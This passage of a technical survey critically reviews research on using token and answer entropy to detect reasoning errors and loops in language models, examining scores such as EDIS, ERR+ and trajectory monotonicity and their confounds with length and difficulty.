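Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, looked for errors in a different way, by combining entropy with the change in the next-token distribution from one position to the next. For a distribution $p_t$ at position $t$, they define instability as:

$$I_t = \text{JSD}(p_t, p_{t-1}) + H(p_t)$$

The score for a trace is its highest value of $I_t$. Six Llama and Qwen models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters answered the full GSM8K test set, and the score detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.71. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, the AUROC was 0.57 to 0.68. When the researchers used only the first 50 tokens of each GSM8K trace, the AUROC fell to 0.57 to 0.65. This limit removes most of the advantage that longer traces have in producing a high maximum.

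The divergence term adds very little. In a test on 300 GSM8K problems with Llama 3.2 1B, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.657, the highest entropy alone had 0.650, and the highest divergence alone had 0.511, close to chance. This is probably because successive positions in a text usually call for different words. If a model confidently predicts "the" and then "number", the two distributions barely overlap, and their divergence is close to the maximum of 0.69 nats. Nearly every trace contains such a pair, so the highest divergence hardly differs between traces. Chen, Cheng and colleagues offer a related explanation, that the truncated token lists they used often had little in common.

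They also sorted 100 GSM8K traces from Llama 3.2 1B by the position of peak instability, first over the whole trace and then within the first 50 tokens.

| Position of the peak | Right answers, whole trace | Right answers, first 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 26 of 57 (46%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Second quarter | 10 of 29 (35%) | 16 of 34 (47%) |
| Second half | 2 of 14 (14%) | 15 of 53 (28%) |

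Chen, Cheng and colleagues call an early peak that the model recovers from "corrective" and a late one that ends in failure "destructive". They suggest that a model needs some remaining text to settle on a sound line of reasoning after a disruption. Their analysis of only the first 50 tokens helps answer the objection that late peaks simply leave no time to recover, because every peak in it occurs near the start of the response. But the whole-trace result includes only 14 late peaks, and two more correct answers among those traces would have doubled their accuracy. The difficult calculations may also come later in harder problems, in which case the timing of a peak would reflect the problem as much as the model's ability to recover.

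This finding need not conflict with Zhu and colleagues' result that most failures begin early, because the two percentages measure different things. An early peak was the best available sign of success, but 31 of the 62 traces with wrong answers in the table also had their peak in the first quarter.

On ReClor, a multiple-choice test of logical reasoning, the relationship reversed, and right answers almost always had higher instability than wrong ones (AUROC 0.054). Llama 3.2 1B answered only about eight of the 300 questions correctly, so the result is weak evidence about logical reasoning in general. Still, it shows that a model can be wrong nearly all the time without unusual spikes, and that its few correct answers can be the more unstable ones.

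### How many spikes are errors

An average rise in entropy at failure onsets says something about the chance of a spike given an onset. A monitor needs the reverse, the chance that a spike marks an onset:

$$P(\text{onset} \mid \text{spike}) = \frac{P(\text{spike} \mid \text{onset})\,P(\text{onset})}{P(\text{spike})}$$

Suppose a failed trace has 100 steps, ten of them have spikes, and the failure begins at just one step. Even if that step always has a spike, only one spike in ten marks the start of a failure. If half of all traces are correct and contain just as many spikes, the figure falls to one in twenty. The ratio is worse for single tokens, since one in five exceeded Wang and colleagues' threshold.

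Zhu and colleagues do not report how often spikes occurred without an onset, or how often their trigger fired in traces that would have ended correctly anyway. The trigger may fire often, because it checks the first token of each step, which is frequently a connective, and connectives are among the most uncertain tokens.

The published GUARD examples also show that a spike can follow correct work. In one, the 7-billion-parameter model had to find the wavelength of light from a transition between two very high energy levels of an atom. It correctly calculated 4.49 cm, and the spike came as it began to comment on the result. Without GUARD, the model concluded that atoms could not emit such long waves and used the rest of its budget looking for a nonexistent mistake. With GUARD, it checked how wavelength scales between energy levels and kept its answer.

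Many spikes involve even less than that. In *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (2025), an adaptive threshold on two distilled DeepSeek models mostly flagged words such as "the", "so", "but" and "that". The paper interprets these as decision points, though a choice between "so" and "thus" would also exceed the threshold. *TreeAdv* (2026), a training method that branches at high-entropy tokens, excludes a list of them, including spaces, brackets and the symbols that format equations, because alternatives there rarely differ in meaning. Sometimes they do, as with the parenthesis in the electricity problem, so the type of token alone is not enough to tell whether a spike matters.

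Word choice also doesn't show whether a trace is failing. *HTPO* (2026) found that logical connectives were much more common among high-entropy tokens than among low-entropy ones in both correct and incorrect responses. Findings from work on shortening reasoning traces are also mixed on what high-entropy tokens contribute. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one experiment in which removing high-entropy steps sharply reduced accuracy, and another in which removing high-entropy tokens could improve it.

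*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to a count of false alarms. Four annotators checked the steps that several detectors flagged in logic puzzles, arithmetic games and planning problems. One detector flagged the steps in which Qwen3-8B had the lowest token confidence, a measure related to entropy but not identical to it. The annotators confirmed only 11 per cent of these steps as unsupported deductions, meaning steps that did not follow from what the model had already established. The detector also found only 11 per cent of all the unsupported deductions confirmed across the methods.

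Most of the steps that this and the other simple detectors flagged were ordinary parts of reasoning, such as a first derivation, a check, or a remark like "Let me see". Li and colleagues compared these detectors with their own method, which tracks what each step depends on. Annotators confirmed that 78 per cent of the steps it flagged were unsupported deductions. However, that method needs a formal description of each puzzle and a way to calculate whether a solution is still reachable, and most questions people ask a model have neither. The sample was also small, and a detector based on entropy might do better on competition mathematics. Even so, 11 per cent is far below the reliability that an average curve with a clear peak at the onset might suggest.

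## The course of entropy over a whole trace

Averaging entropy over a whole trace discards the order of the steps. Suppose the mean entropy of successive steps in one trace is 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 nats, and another trace has the same values in reverse. Both average 0.5 nats, but the falling curve could mean that the model was settling on a solution, and the rising one that its reasoning was failing. If the shape of the curve is related to correctness, a score based on it could detect errors that the mean misses.

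Researchers have tested this idea on curves of token entropy and on curves of the model's uncertainty about the final answer after each step.

### Bursts and rebounds

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EDIS*, propose an Entropy Dynamics Instability Score for token-entropy curves. They had noticed two patterns in wrong solutions: "bursts", where entropy climbs over several tokens, and "rebounds", where it falls to a low value and then rises sharply. For a trace of $T$ tokens with entropies $H_1, \dots, H_T$, the score counts both:

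$$S_{\text{burst}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T-w} \mathbb{1}\left[H_{t+w} - H_t > \tau_b\right] \qquad S_{\text{rebound}} = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \mathbb{1}\left[H_t - \min_{s<t} H_s > \tau_r\right]$$

Here $w$ is the size of a sliding window, $\tau_b$ and $\tau_r$ are thresholds, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The average of the two counts is then multiplied by a factor that grows with the variance of the entropies:

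$$\text{EDIS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(S_{\text{burst}} + S_{\text{rebound}}\right)\left(1 + \text{Var}(H)\right)$$

The table applies this to an invented trace of eight tokens, with a window of 2 and both thresholds at 1.0.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.03 |
| Change from two positions earlier | – | – | −0.85 | 1.58 | 0.05 | −1.6 | 1.1 | 0.03 |
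| Height above the earlier minimum | – | −0.88 | 0.03 | 1.58 | 0.08 | −0.02 | 1.2 | 0.03 |

Two of the changes over two positions exceed 1.0, which gives two bursts. Two of the heights above the minimum also exceed 1.0, which gives two rebounds. The variance is 0.365, so the score is 2 × 1.365, or about 2.73.

The same two tokens produce all four counts, and neither comes at the end of a sustained climb. The burst formula compares only the two ends of the window, so a single high value after a low one can register as a burst. Sorting the eight entropies from lowest to highest would produce the steady climb that a burst should be, but would lower the score to 2.05.

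The rebound count has a similar weakness. After a token with almost no entropy, the running minimum stays near zero for the rest of the trace, so every later token above the threshold counts as a rebound. If entropy dipped to zero once and then stayed at 2 nats for 50 tokens, the formula would count 50 rebounds. Near-zero entropy is common. About half the tokens in Wang and colleagues' traces had an entropy below 0.01 nats. EDIS is therefore probably close to the number of high-entropy tokens multiplied by the variance factor. Shuffling the tokens of real traces and scoring them again would show how much token order affects the score.

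Neither count is adjusted for length. If the eight-token trace repeats once, it has four bursts and four rebounds, its variance stays the same, and its score doubles to about 5.46. A longer trace can therefore score as more unstable even when its entropy follows the same pattern.

### How well EDIS detects wrong answers

Zhu, Wu and colleagues tested EDIS on 26,356 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using four mathematics benchmarks and three temperatures. It reached an AUROC of 0.804, compared with 0.673 for mean entropy. Of the tenth of responses with the lowest EDIS, 91.1 per cent were right, against 61.0 per cent of the tenth with the lowest mean entropy.

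They attribute the difference to the way entropy changes during a response. But mean entropy is divided by the number of tokens and EDIS is not, so EDIS also reflects the length of the response. They report no control for length, such as the AUROC of the token count alone or of EDIS divided by the token count. Either would help show whether EDIS measures more than the tendency of wrong answers to be longer.

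Response length might also explain their other counts. When they counted every change of more than 0.7 between neighbouring tokens, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 82.0 changes in wrong responses and 49.3 in right ones. The result would be the same if wrong responses were 66 per cent longer and changes were no more frequent. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the averages were 133.8 in wrong responses and 36.9 in right ones.

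Pooling the benchmarks and temperatures may also have raised the AUROC. Harder problems and higher temperatures usually produce both more errors and more high-entropy tokens. A score can therefore get a high AUROC partly by separating AIME responses from GSM8K responses, even if it can't separate correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem.

The failures may have been unusually easy to detect. A wrong response that Zhu, Wu and colleagues show in detail contains Thai characters and the stray fragment "cheduler", and these meaningless tokens have high entropy. The model answered only about 36 per cent of the GSM8K questions correctly, slightly less than its 38 per cent on the much harder AMC problems. This suggests that many of the GSM8K failures came from garbled text or the wrong format rather than mistakes in arithmetic.

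Selecting among several responses to one problem is a fairer test, because the problem's difficulty is the same for all of them. Zhu, Wu and colleagues generated up to 128 responses per problem and kept the eight with the lowest EDIS. The table shows the average accuracy of the responses they kept.

| Model | 8 responses, no selection | Lowest 8 of 128 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.9% | 54.5% | 24.6 |
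| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40.9% | 61.9% | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 58.8% | 62.2% | 3.4 |

The gain was small for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the strongest of the three models. It already solved more than 80 per cent of the problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, so it had little room to improve there. It gained 7.9 points on AMC and 4.3 on AIME, but these tests have only 40 and 30 problems. Length could still explain part of the gains for all three models, since shorter responses tend to have lower EDIS.

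Another test used a weighted vote among responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with each response's answer given a weight of 1/(score + 0.1). With the largest pool of responses, weighting by EDIS gave an accuracy of 60.6 per cent, compared with 50.9 for mean entropy and 46.2 for an ordinary majority vote. On AMC, however, EDIS weighting was less accurate than the majority vote, at 55.8 per cent compared with 57.5.

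The weighting formula gives an advantage to scores that vary widely. In Zhu, Wu and colleagues' example, the right response had an EDIS value of 7.9 and the wrong one 110.8, so the right one would get about 14 times as much weight. The two responses' mean entropies were 0.16 and 0.57, which would give the right one only 2.6 times as much. Some of EDIS's lead could therefore come from its scale, even if it ranked the responses no better.

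Zhu, Wu and colleagues also used EDIS in reinforcement learning, giving more weight to stable correct responses and unstable wrong ones. Combined with selection at test time, this raised majority-vote accuracy on AMC from 59.1 to 66.8 per cent, while selection alone reached 62.1. Responses were also shorter across the main training runs, at 453 to 525 tokens instead of 620 to 646.

Throughout 500 training steps, wrong responses had 1.9 to 2.7 times as many spikes as right ones. But the counts fell for both groups, so a cut-off on the total score would need recalibrating as the model changed. The published thresholds for single spikes are 1.36 for bursts and 1.33 for rebounds, and Zhu, Wu and colleagues advise recalibrating these for new models.

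### Entropy drops in correct traces

If spikes are a sign of failure, a reward for large falls in entropy seems an odd way to improve a model, because a large fall can only follow a high value. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, nevertheless report that correct traces contain more frequent and larger drops in token entropy than incorrect ones. Their score adds up the drops, ignoring those of 0.01 nats or less, and divides by the logarithm of the length of the reasoning:

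$$\text{ERR} = \frac{\sum_{t=2}^{T} \max(H_{t-1} - H_t - 0.01,\ 0)}{\ln(T+1)}$$

The eight-token trace above scores 1.64, and its repeated version scores 2.55. Repeating the trace makes it look better by this measure but more likely to be wrong by EDIS.

The conflict follows from simple bookkeeping. Over any trace, the total of the drops equals the total of the rises plus the difference between the first and last entropies:

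$$\text{drops} = \text{rises} + H_1 - H_T$$

For the eight tokens, this is 3.65 = 2.78 + 0.87. In a long trace, the first and last entropy values have little effect, and Jiang and colleagues found that total rises and drops were nearly equal on GSM8K. A long trace therefore can't have many large drops without rises of about the same total size, and EDIS penalizes those rises.

The evidence that entropy drops more in correct traces comes from AIME 2024. Jiang and colleagues plotted a smoothed running mean, the average of all token entropies up to each point, and it fell more sharply in correct traces than in incorrect ones. Later tokens in correct traces therefore had lower entropy compared with earlier ones. The plot doesn't show that individual drops were larger or more common, and Jiang and colleagues report neither an AUROC nor separate drop counts for correct and incorrect traces.

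Kim and colleagues had found that token entropy on the same exam fell at similar rates in correct and incorrect traces. The two studies used different models and smoothing methods, and possibly a different mix of problems. When all attempts are pooled, the correct traces come mostly from easier problems, so the two curves could differ even if correct and incorrect traces looked alike on each problem.

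Jiang and colleagues used this observation in a two-phase training method. The first phase gave correct responses a bonus for entropy drops, and the second rewarded responses that were short compared with others for the same problem. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 68.4 per cent in the best of four runs, and the mean of the four runs was 66.1. Training that rewarded only correct answers reached 64.2. Because the bonus applied only to responses already known to be correct, the results do not show whether entropy drops can identify wrong ones.

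In the first phase, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 84.6 to 88.1 per cent while entropy drops of more than about 0.5 nats became more common, rising from 6.5 to 12.8 per 100 tokens. Responses became shorter, but the average number of these drops per response still increased, from roughly 135 to 206. In the EDIS training runs, by contrast, spikes became rarer as the model improved. The number of large entropy changes in a trace therefore depends heavily on what the training rewarded, which makes it a poor basis for comparing models.

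### Levels, slopes and irregularity

Grünefeld and colleagues, whose study is in the ICML 2026 programme, let a classifier learn which features of the curve matter. Their "uncertainty trace profile" includes the early, middle and late means, the slope, and how closely the curve follows a straight line.

They calculated these five features for three measures of uncertainty: entropy, the $p(1-p)$ measure described earlier, and how sensitive a token's probability is to small changes in the model's parameters. They applied each measure to both the next token and the model's eventual answer, which gives 30 features. On GSM8K, most of the useful information came from the next-token features. For Llama 3.1, these alone reached an AUROC of 0.781, compared with 0.682 for the answer features.

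For most measures, incorrect traces had higher uncertainty in all three parts, and their uncertainty fell less from start to finish. The paper's abstract also describes a steeper decline in correct traces. Its discussion section instead calls a steep decline a sign of error, but the detailed results support the abstract.

The results for irregularity differed between models. In Llama 3.1, incorrect traces deviated more from a straight line than correct ones, as expected from the EDIS account of instability. In the two models trained to reason, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-0.6B, incorrect traces were smoother than correct ones. A detector that flagged irregular curves would therefore tend to flag correct traces more often than incorrect ones in those two models.

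It is unclear how much the shape adds to the averages. The logistic regression put more weight on slope and fit as more of the trace became available, but weights are a poor guide to the value of overlapping features, and these features overlap because the slope largely follows from the early and late means. Comparing the AUROC of the three means alone with that of the full profile would be more informative, but Grünefeld and colleagues do not report this comparison.

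They also report no test of length alone. Averages do not automatically grow with length, but slopes can depend on it. If the slope is measured per token, a fall of 0.3 nats gives a slope of −0.003 over 100 tokens and −0.001 over 300, so the longer trace has a flatter slope for the same total fall.

The best GSM8K model had a near-chance result on ProntoQA, but not every model did. With the same type of classifier, the AUROC on ProntoQA was 0.799 for Llama 3.1 and 0.55 to 0.67 for the other three.

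### Uncertainty about the answer after each step

Token entropy mixes doubt about the solution with doubt about the wording. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, avoids this by measuring answer entropy during the reasoning:

1. The model writes one complete solution, and a program divides it into steps.
2. After each step, the model writes five short continuations from that point, each ending in an answer.
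3. The entropy of the five answers gives one point on the curve.
4. The trace counts as "monotone" if entropy never rises by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next.

In a first run on 300 GSM8K problems with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 221 traces were monotone. Of these, 68.8 per cent ended in the right answer, compared with 46.8 per cent of the rest. Answering only the problems with monotone traces therefore raised accuracy from 63.0 to 68.8 per cent, at a coverage of 73.7 per cent.

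The total fall in entropy had almost no relation to accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.06). The number of rises mattered more than their size. Accuracy was 50.8 per cent for traces with one rise and 28.6 per cent for traces with two or more. Zhao concludes that a consistent fall in entropy is a better sign of a correct answer than a large one.

However, a trace also counts as monotone if its entropy stays constant. If a problem is so easy that all five continuations agree from the start, the entropy is zero throughout. The total fall is then zero, and the answer is probably right. Easy problems could therefore produce much of the contrast between shape and size.

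Zhao partly tested this by grouping problems by how well three independent solutions agreed, a rough measure of difficulty. Monotone traces were still 18 to 24 points more accurate within each group. Three solutions allow only three levels of agreement, so problems in the same group could still differ considerably in difficulty.

With five continuations, chance also has a large effect. Suppose each continuation has a constant 10 per cent probability of giving a different answer from the usual one. All five will then give the usual answer about 59 per cent of the time. For two neighbouring steps, there is a 24 per cent chance that the first five agree and the second five do not, which counts as a rise in entropy even though the model's uncertainty has not changed. Longer traces have more steps at which this can happen. In the first run, 81.2 per cent of traces with up to three steps were monotone,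 compared with 64.7 per cent of those with at least six.

Unlike the work on EDIS, this study controls for length. After Zhao removed the linear effect of the number of steps, monotonicity still had a correlation of 0.18 with correctness. But trusting shorter traces first worked as well as using monotonicity when averaged over all levels of coverage. Monotonicity did better at 73.7 per cent coverage, where it gained 5.8 points and choosing by length gained 2.6.

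The later runs support the direction of the finding more than its original size.

| Model and problems | Monotone traces | Accuracy if monotone | Accuracy otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 300 from GSM8K | 73.7% | 68.8% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all 1,319 from GSM8K | 68.1% | 93.2% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 500 from MATH | 27.0% | 63.7% | 30.4% |
| Mistral-7B, 300 from GSM8K | 39.7% | 72.3% | 37.6% |

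The Qwen model scored 63.0 per cent in the first run, but its results on the full GSM8K set imply an overall accuracy of about 89.5 per cent. A random sample of 300 problems is very unlikely to differ that much by chance, so the two runs probably differed in some other way, such as the prompt or how answers were extracted. On the full set, answering only the monotone cases raised accuracy by about 3.7 points. In three more runs of 300 problems, monotone traces were 5 to 14 points more accurate than other traces, with a mean gap of 9.1. The original gap of 21.9 points is therefore probably too high for this model on GSM8K.

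The method also uses many tokens, because each trace needs about 25 short continuations. Zhao estimates the total at 1,500 tokens per problem. Sampling three complete solutions and ranking the problems by how well the solutions agreed took 831 tokens and gave 70.6 per cent accuracy at the same coverage, slightly above the 68.8 per cent for monotonicity.

Guo (2025), in *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, tracks uncertainty about the answer without sampling. A separate model, Qwen3-8B, reads the question, the first $k$ steps of a solution and the known correct answer. At each token of that answer $Y$, Guo records the entropy of the model's prediction and then takes the average:

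$$H(Y \mid C_k) = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|Y|} H_t$$

Here $C_k$ is the question with the first $k$ steps. If the steps help narrow down the answer, this value should fall as $k$ grows. In GPT-4o's and Qwen2.5-32B's solutions to MATH problems, the average curve fell steadily when the final answer was right. When the answer was wrong, the curve stayed flat or rose on harder subjects. On easier subjects it fell, but stayed higher than the curve for right answers.

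Guo suggests discarding solutions whose entropy does not fall and ranking the others by the steepness of the decline, but the size of the fall had no predictive value in Zhao's experiment. The two studies measure different things, however. If five continuations all give the same wrong answer, Zhao's entropy is zero. Guo measures entropy while the model is made to follow the correct answer. After the first tokens of that answer, the model may be continuing text it would have been unlikely to produce, so its entropy can remain high. Using the correct answer may therefore help to separate the curves, but a monitor would not have it.

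Guo's curves also average over different groups of problems. Wrong solutions were longer and came more often from hard problems. Guo stretched or compressed all solutions to the same number of steps before averaging, which makes the curves' shapes comparable but does not remove the differences in difficulty. Guo does not report an AUROC for how well the curve identifies individual errors.

### Early and late parts of the trace

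The studies also appear to disagree about which part of a trace is most informative. Grünefeld and colleagues found that the first 300 tokens were almost enough on GSM8K, with an AUROC of 0.801. Zhao recovered about three quarters of the original accuracy gap from only the first two changes in answer entropy. But Zhu, Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on entropy minimization in which tokens near the final answer gave the strongest signal.

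Part of the disagreement is about what counts as early. GSM8K solutions are short, and Zhao's first two changes took 60 per cent of the computation needed for the full curve. Neither result shows that the first tenth of a 10,000-token trace would be equally informative.

The early and late parts may also contain different information. Grünefeld et al. and Zhao used one trace per problem, so early uncertainty could identify hard problems before the model has made any mistake. Near the end, the model often writes or repeats its answer, so token entropy there is closer to uncertainty about the answer. To separate these effects, researchers could sample several traces per problem and test whether the early part still predicts which ones fail.

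Zhao converted token probabilities into confidence scores and compared them with the share of final answers that were right. The average mismatch rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. This may only be because long solutions were wrong more often, not because late confidence is less reliable. The confidence scores hardly varied. They were near 0.81 at the first step, and their average stayed almost constant afterwards. Such scores would produce a mismatch of roughly 0.312 if half the answers were right. The later figure includes only traces with at least eight steps, of which there were at most 42.

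## Low entropy: early commitment, confident errors and loops

Entropy falls when a model has solved a problem and only has to write out the answer. It also falls when the model follows a wrong method without checking it, or repeats a sentence it has already written many times. In all three cases, nearly every token may have a probability of 99 per cent or more. If the remaining probability belongs to a single alternative token, the entropy is at most about 0.06 nats, whether the reasoning has succeeded or failed.

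### Confidence at the end of a trace

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) measured how answer entropy changes while reasoning models work on competition mathematics. They cut finished traces at several points, such as after a quarter, half and three quarters of the text. At each cut they added an instruction to give a final answer, then sampled eight continuations. Answer entropy is 0 if all eight answers agree, about 0.38 nats if only seven agree, and 2.08 nats if all eight are different.

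For DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-8B, answer entropy fell along the trace and ended low whether the final answer was right or wrong. The curves had similar shapes at every level of difficulty, so Feng and colleagues left answer entropy out of their search for features that predict correctness. They published curves but no AUROC, so answer entropy could still differ slightly between right and wrong answers. The result fits Zhao's finding that the size of the fall in answer entropy was almost unrelated to accuracy.

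This is compatible with the success of self-consistency, which also relies on agreement between samples. Self-consistency samples fresh attempts at the problem, while Feng and colleagues' eight continuations all start from the same trace. If that trace has already concluded that $x = 2$, all eight will probably answer 2, even if fresh attempts might give 2, 3 and 5. Low answer entropy at the end of a trace means that the trace has reached a conclusion, whether or not the model would reach it again.

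Feng and colleagues also tested how strongly a mistake already in the text affects what follows. They took 80 incorrect traces from DeepSeek R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS-120B, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet mark the abandoned branches of reasoning. They compared continuations from just after an abandoned branch with continuations from the same text without that branch.

| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch replaced by a summary | Branch removed |
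|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 25.2% | 27.3% |

Removing the branch raised accuracy in all four comparisons, even though the model had already abandoned it. Part of the gain may come from Feng and colleagues choosing only traces that had failed, since going back to an earlier point gives the model another chance whatever the deleted text contained. Deleting an equally long stretch of sound reasoning would be a useful control. Still, the results suggest that a model can be confident in a wrong answer partly because of what it has already written.

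### Committed failure and persistent uncertainty

Thoria and colleagues tried to find out when a model settles on a wrong path, using only the log-probabilities from one trace per question. They computed the mean and maximum of five measures (entropy, margin, top-token negative log-probability, nucleus size and near-ties) over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and over the whole trace. For each length, they trained a logistic regression on these ten features to predict wrong answers and measured its PR-AUC on held-out questions.

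If a short opening stretch predicts failure better than the whole trace, they call it "committed failure" and the length with the highest PR-AUC the "commitment point". They reason that the model has committed to a wrong path by then, so later tokens only add noise. If the whole trace predicts failure best, they call it "persistent uncertainty", because the model never settles and each further token adds information.

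They applied this to nine models and four benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. They classed 14 of 23 model-dataset configurations as committed failure and nine as persistent uncertainty. The same model could fall into both classes. Qwen3.5-122B, for example, showed committed failure on MATH-500 and persistent uncertainty on GPQA Diamond.

The table shows the best early result for four configurations. A positive difference means the opening stretch gave a higher PR-AUC than the whole trace.

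| Model and benchmark | Class | Best early length | Difference in PR-AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MATH-500 | Committed | 256 tokens | +0.060 (0.016 to 0.132) |
| Gemma 4 31B, LiveCodeBench | Committed | 256 tokens | +0.056 (0.015 to 0.105) |
| GPT-4o, GPQA Diamond | Committed | 1,024 tokens | +0.005 (−0.004 to 0.015) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | Persistent | 2,048 tokens | −0.005 (−0.014 to 0.001) |

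Gemma's result on LiveCodeBench is one of the clearest, with a PR-AUC of 0.430 from the first 256 tokens and 0.374 from the whole trace. The interval for the difference excludes zero in only three of the 14 committed configurations. One of these covers just the easiest MATH-500 problems for Gemma, because Thoria and colleagues split that set into four configurations by difficulty. Pooled over the committed configurations, the advantage of the early tokens was 0.013 (0.005 to 0.020), which would rarely matter to someone choosing a detector.

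The statistical tests make the evidence look stronger than it is. Thoria and colleagues report that the early stretch did better in all 14 committed configurations. If each result were a coin toss, that would happen about once in 16,000 trials. But they classed a configuration as committed only if an early stretch did better, so the 14 out of 14 follows from the definition. They also used the same data to choose the best of up to six lengths for the early stretch. If early and full traces were equally informative and the six comparisons were independent, at least one would favour the early stretch 98 per cent of the time. The real comparisons overlap, which lowers that figure, but picking the best still exaggerates the advantage.

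The persistent class has a similar problem, because its definition requires the whole trace to do better than every early stretch. Thoria and colleagues describe three of the nine as borderline, with differences within 0.003 of zero, but their detailed results list best early advantages of 0.008, 0.016 and 0.065 for them. If the last figure is correct, a configuration with a larger early advantage than any in the table counts as persistent.

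Trace length could also produce the persistent pattern. When wrong answers have longer traces, the maximum over the whole trace can detect them through length alone, while the maximum over the first 256 tokens mostly can't. Thoria and colleagues removed everything after the final answer to limit this effect, but the reasoning itself could still differ in length. They also found no systematic difference in trace length between right and wrong answers, but this doesn't show whether wrong answers had longer traces within each configuration.

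Even a clear early peak would not prove that the model had committed to anything, because the classification depends on where the features predict failure best, not on whether entropy falls afterwards. High uncertainty in the first 256 tokens might just identify hard problems, and routine calculation in later tokens might dilute that signal. A more direct test would sample several continuations from the proposed commitment point. If the model had committed to a wrong path, nearly all of them should end in the same wrong answer.

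Thoria and colleagues sampled complete answers from three models on GPQA Diamond to test what their two classes imply for self-consistency. A committed model should repeat the same mistake across samples, so agreement should be a poor guide to correctness and features from a single trace should help most. Adding the features to the agreement rate raised PR-AUC by 0.026 for Gemma, the committed model, and by 0.035 and 0.045 for two Qwen models with persistent uncertainty. This is the opposite of the expected order, although all three gains are small enough to be due to chance. The features still improved detection slightly for every model, and they require nothing beyond the existing samples.

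The features may be more useful for deciding which questions need repeated sampling. Thoria and colleagues skipped it for the questions on which a single trace looked most confident. With Gemma, they could skip 30 per cent of questions and still catch all 20 of the failures that self-consistency would have flagged. With Qwen3.5-9B, they caught 92 per cent of 24 failures at the same skip rate. The two classes differ by about two missed failures, too few to show that they need different treatment. Removing the text after the answer mattered more. Without that step, the share of failures caught with Gemma at the same skip rate fell from 100 to 65 per cent.

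### How loops lower entropy

The confidence that Pipis and colleagues observed in repeated text grows gradually from a fairly normal next-token distribution at the start of the loop. They built a small artificial task to study how a loop begins and why it is hard to leave.

In this task, a transformer with about 85 million parameters has to walk through a graph from a start point to a goal. The start leads to a junction with five paths, only one of which reaches the goal. At each point in the training examples, the walk moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3. Returning is easy to learn, but choosing the right path is hard. A model that can't tell the paths apart splits the 0.7 equally, giving each path 0.14. Returning to the start, at 0.3, is then the most probable move, so greedy decoding selects it every time.

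The entropy at that junction is high, at about 1.74 nats. The loop therefore begins because the model is uncertain how to make progress but certain how to go back. Greedy decoding reached the goal in only 5.5 per cent of cases, although picking a path at random would succeed in 20 per cent. Pipis and colleagues saw something similar in a 1.5-billion-parameter model working on an AIME problem. It kept restating an easy fact instead of taking the next step, but a larger model that continued from the same text made substantial progress.

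They reproduced the growing confidence by adding examples to the training data in which the walk only looped. One example in a thousand was enough. The probability of returning to the start was almost unchanged early in a walk, but it rose towards 1 as the loop continued. Without those examples, it stayed roughly constant. In this small model, repetition raised confidence only when the training data included examples of continued repetition. Language models could learn the same pattern from repeated passages in their much larger training data.

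*Circular Reasoning* attributes loops to the model's attention to earlier positions. The distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave most of its attention to the first few tokens and the most recent 128. As a loop continues, the recent text fills with copies of the same sentence. The model attends to these copies, which makes it more likely to produce another.

*Circular Reasoning* also measured entropy inside the loops. In its two examples from this model, one a loop of numbers and the other a loop of statements, entropy dropped towards zero as soon as the loop began, and the highest logit rose sharply. Pipis and colleagues describe a more gradual change. Both accounts rest on examples, and the difference may depend on where the researchers mark the start of a loop, since a model can repeat an idea in new words before it begins to copy whole sentences.

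A loop differs from an ordinary trace in that its entropy falls to near zero and stays there, which is called entropy collapse. A near-zero value at a single token is not a useful warning, because such values are common in ordinary traces. Ordinary traces also contain frequent high-entropy tokens, so a run of several hundred tokens without one would be unusual.

Once entropy has collapsed, the model is unlikely to escape the loop. If each token in a repeated 30-token sentence has a 99.9 per cent chance of following the pattern, the model will complete one copy without deviating about 97 per cent of the time, and 20 copies in a row about 55 per cent of the time. If the chance per token is 99.99 per cent, it will complete 20 copies in a row 94 per cent of the time.

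A model's output can also be correct when entropy stays low for a long stretch. The decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats the digits 142857 forever, and a model that writes out 300 digits of it should be confident about nearly all of them. Copying a long formula or a block of code can also keep entropy low. Word-for-word loops are simpler to detect by counting repeated passages in the text, which requires no probabilities, so entropy collapse would mostly confirm what the text already shows.

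### Warning signs before a loop

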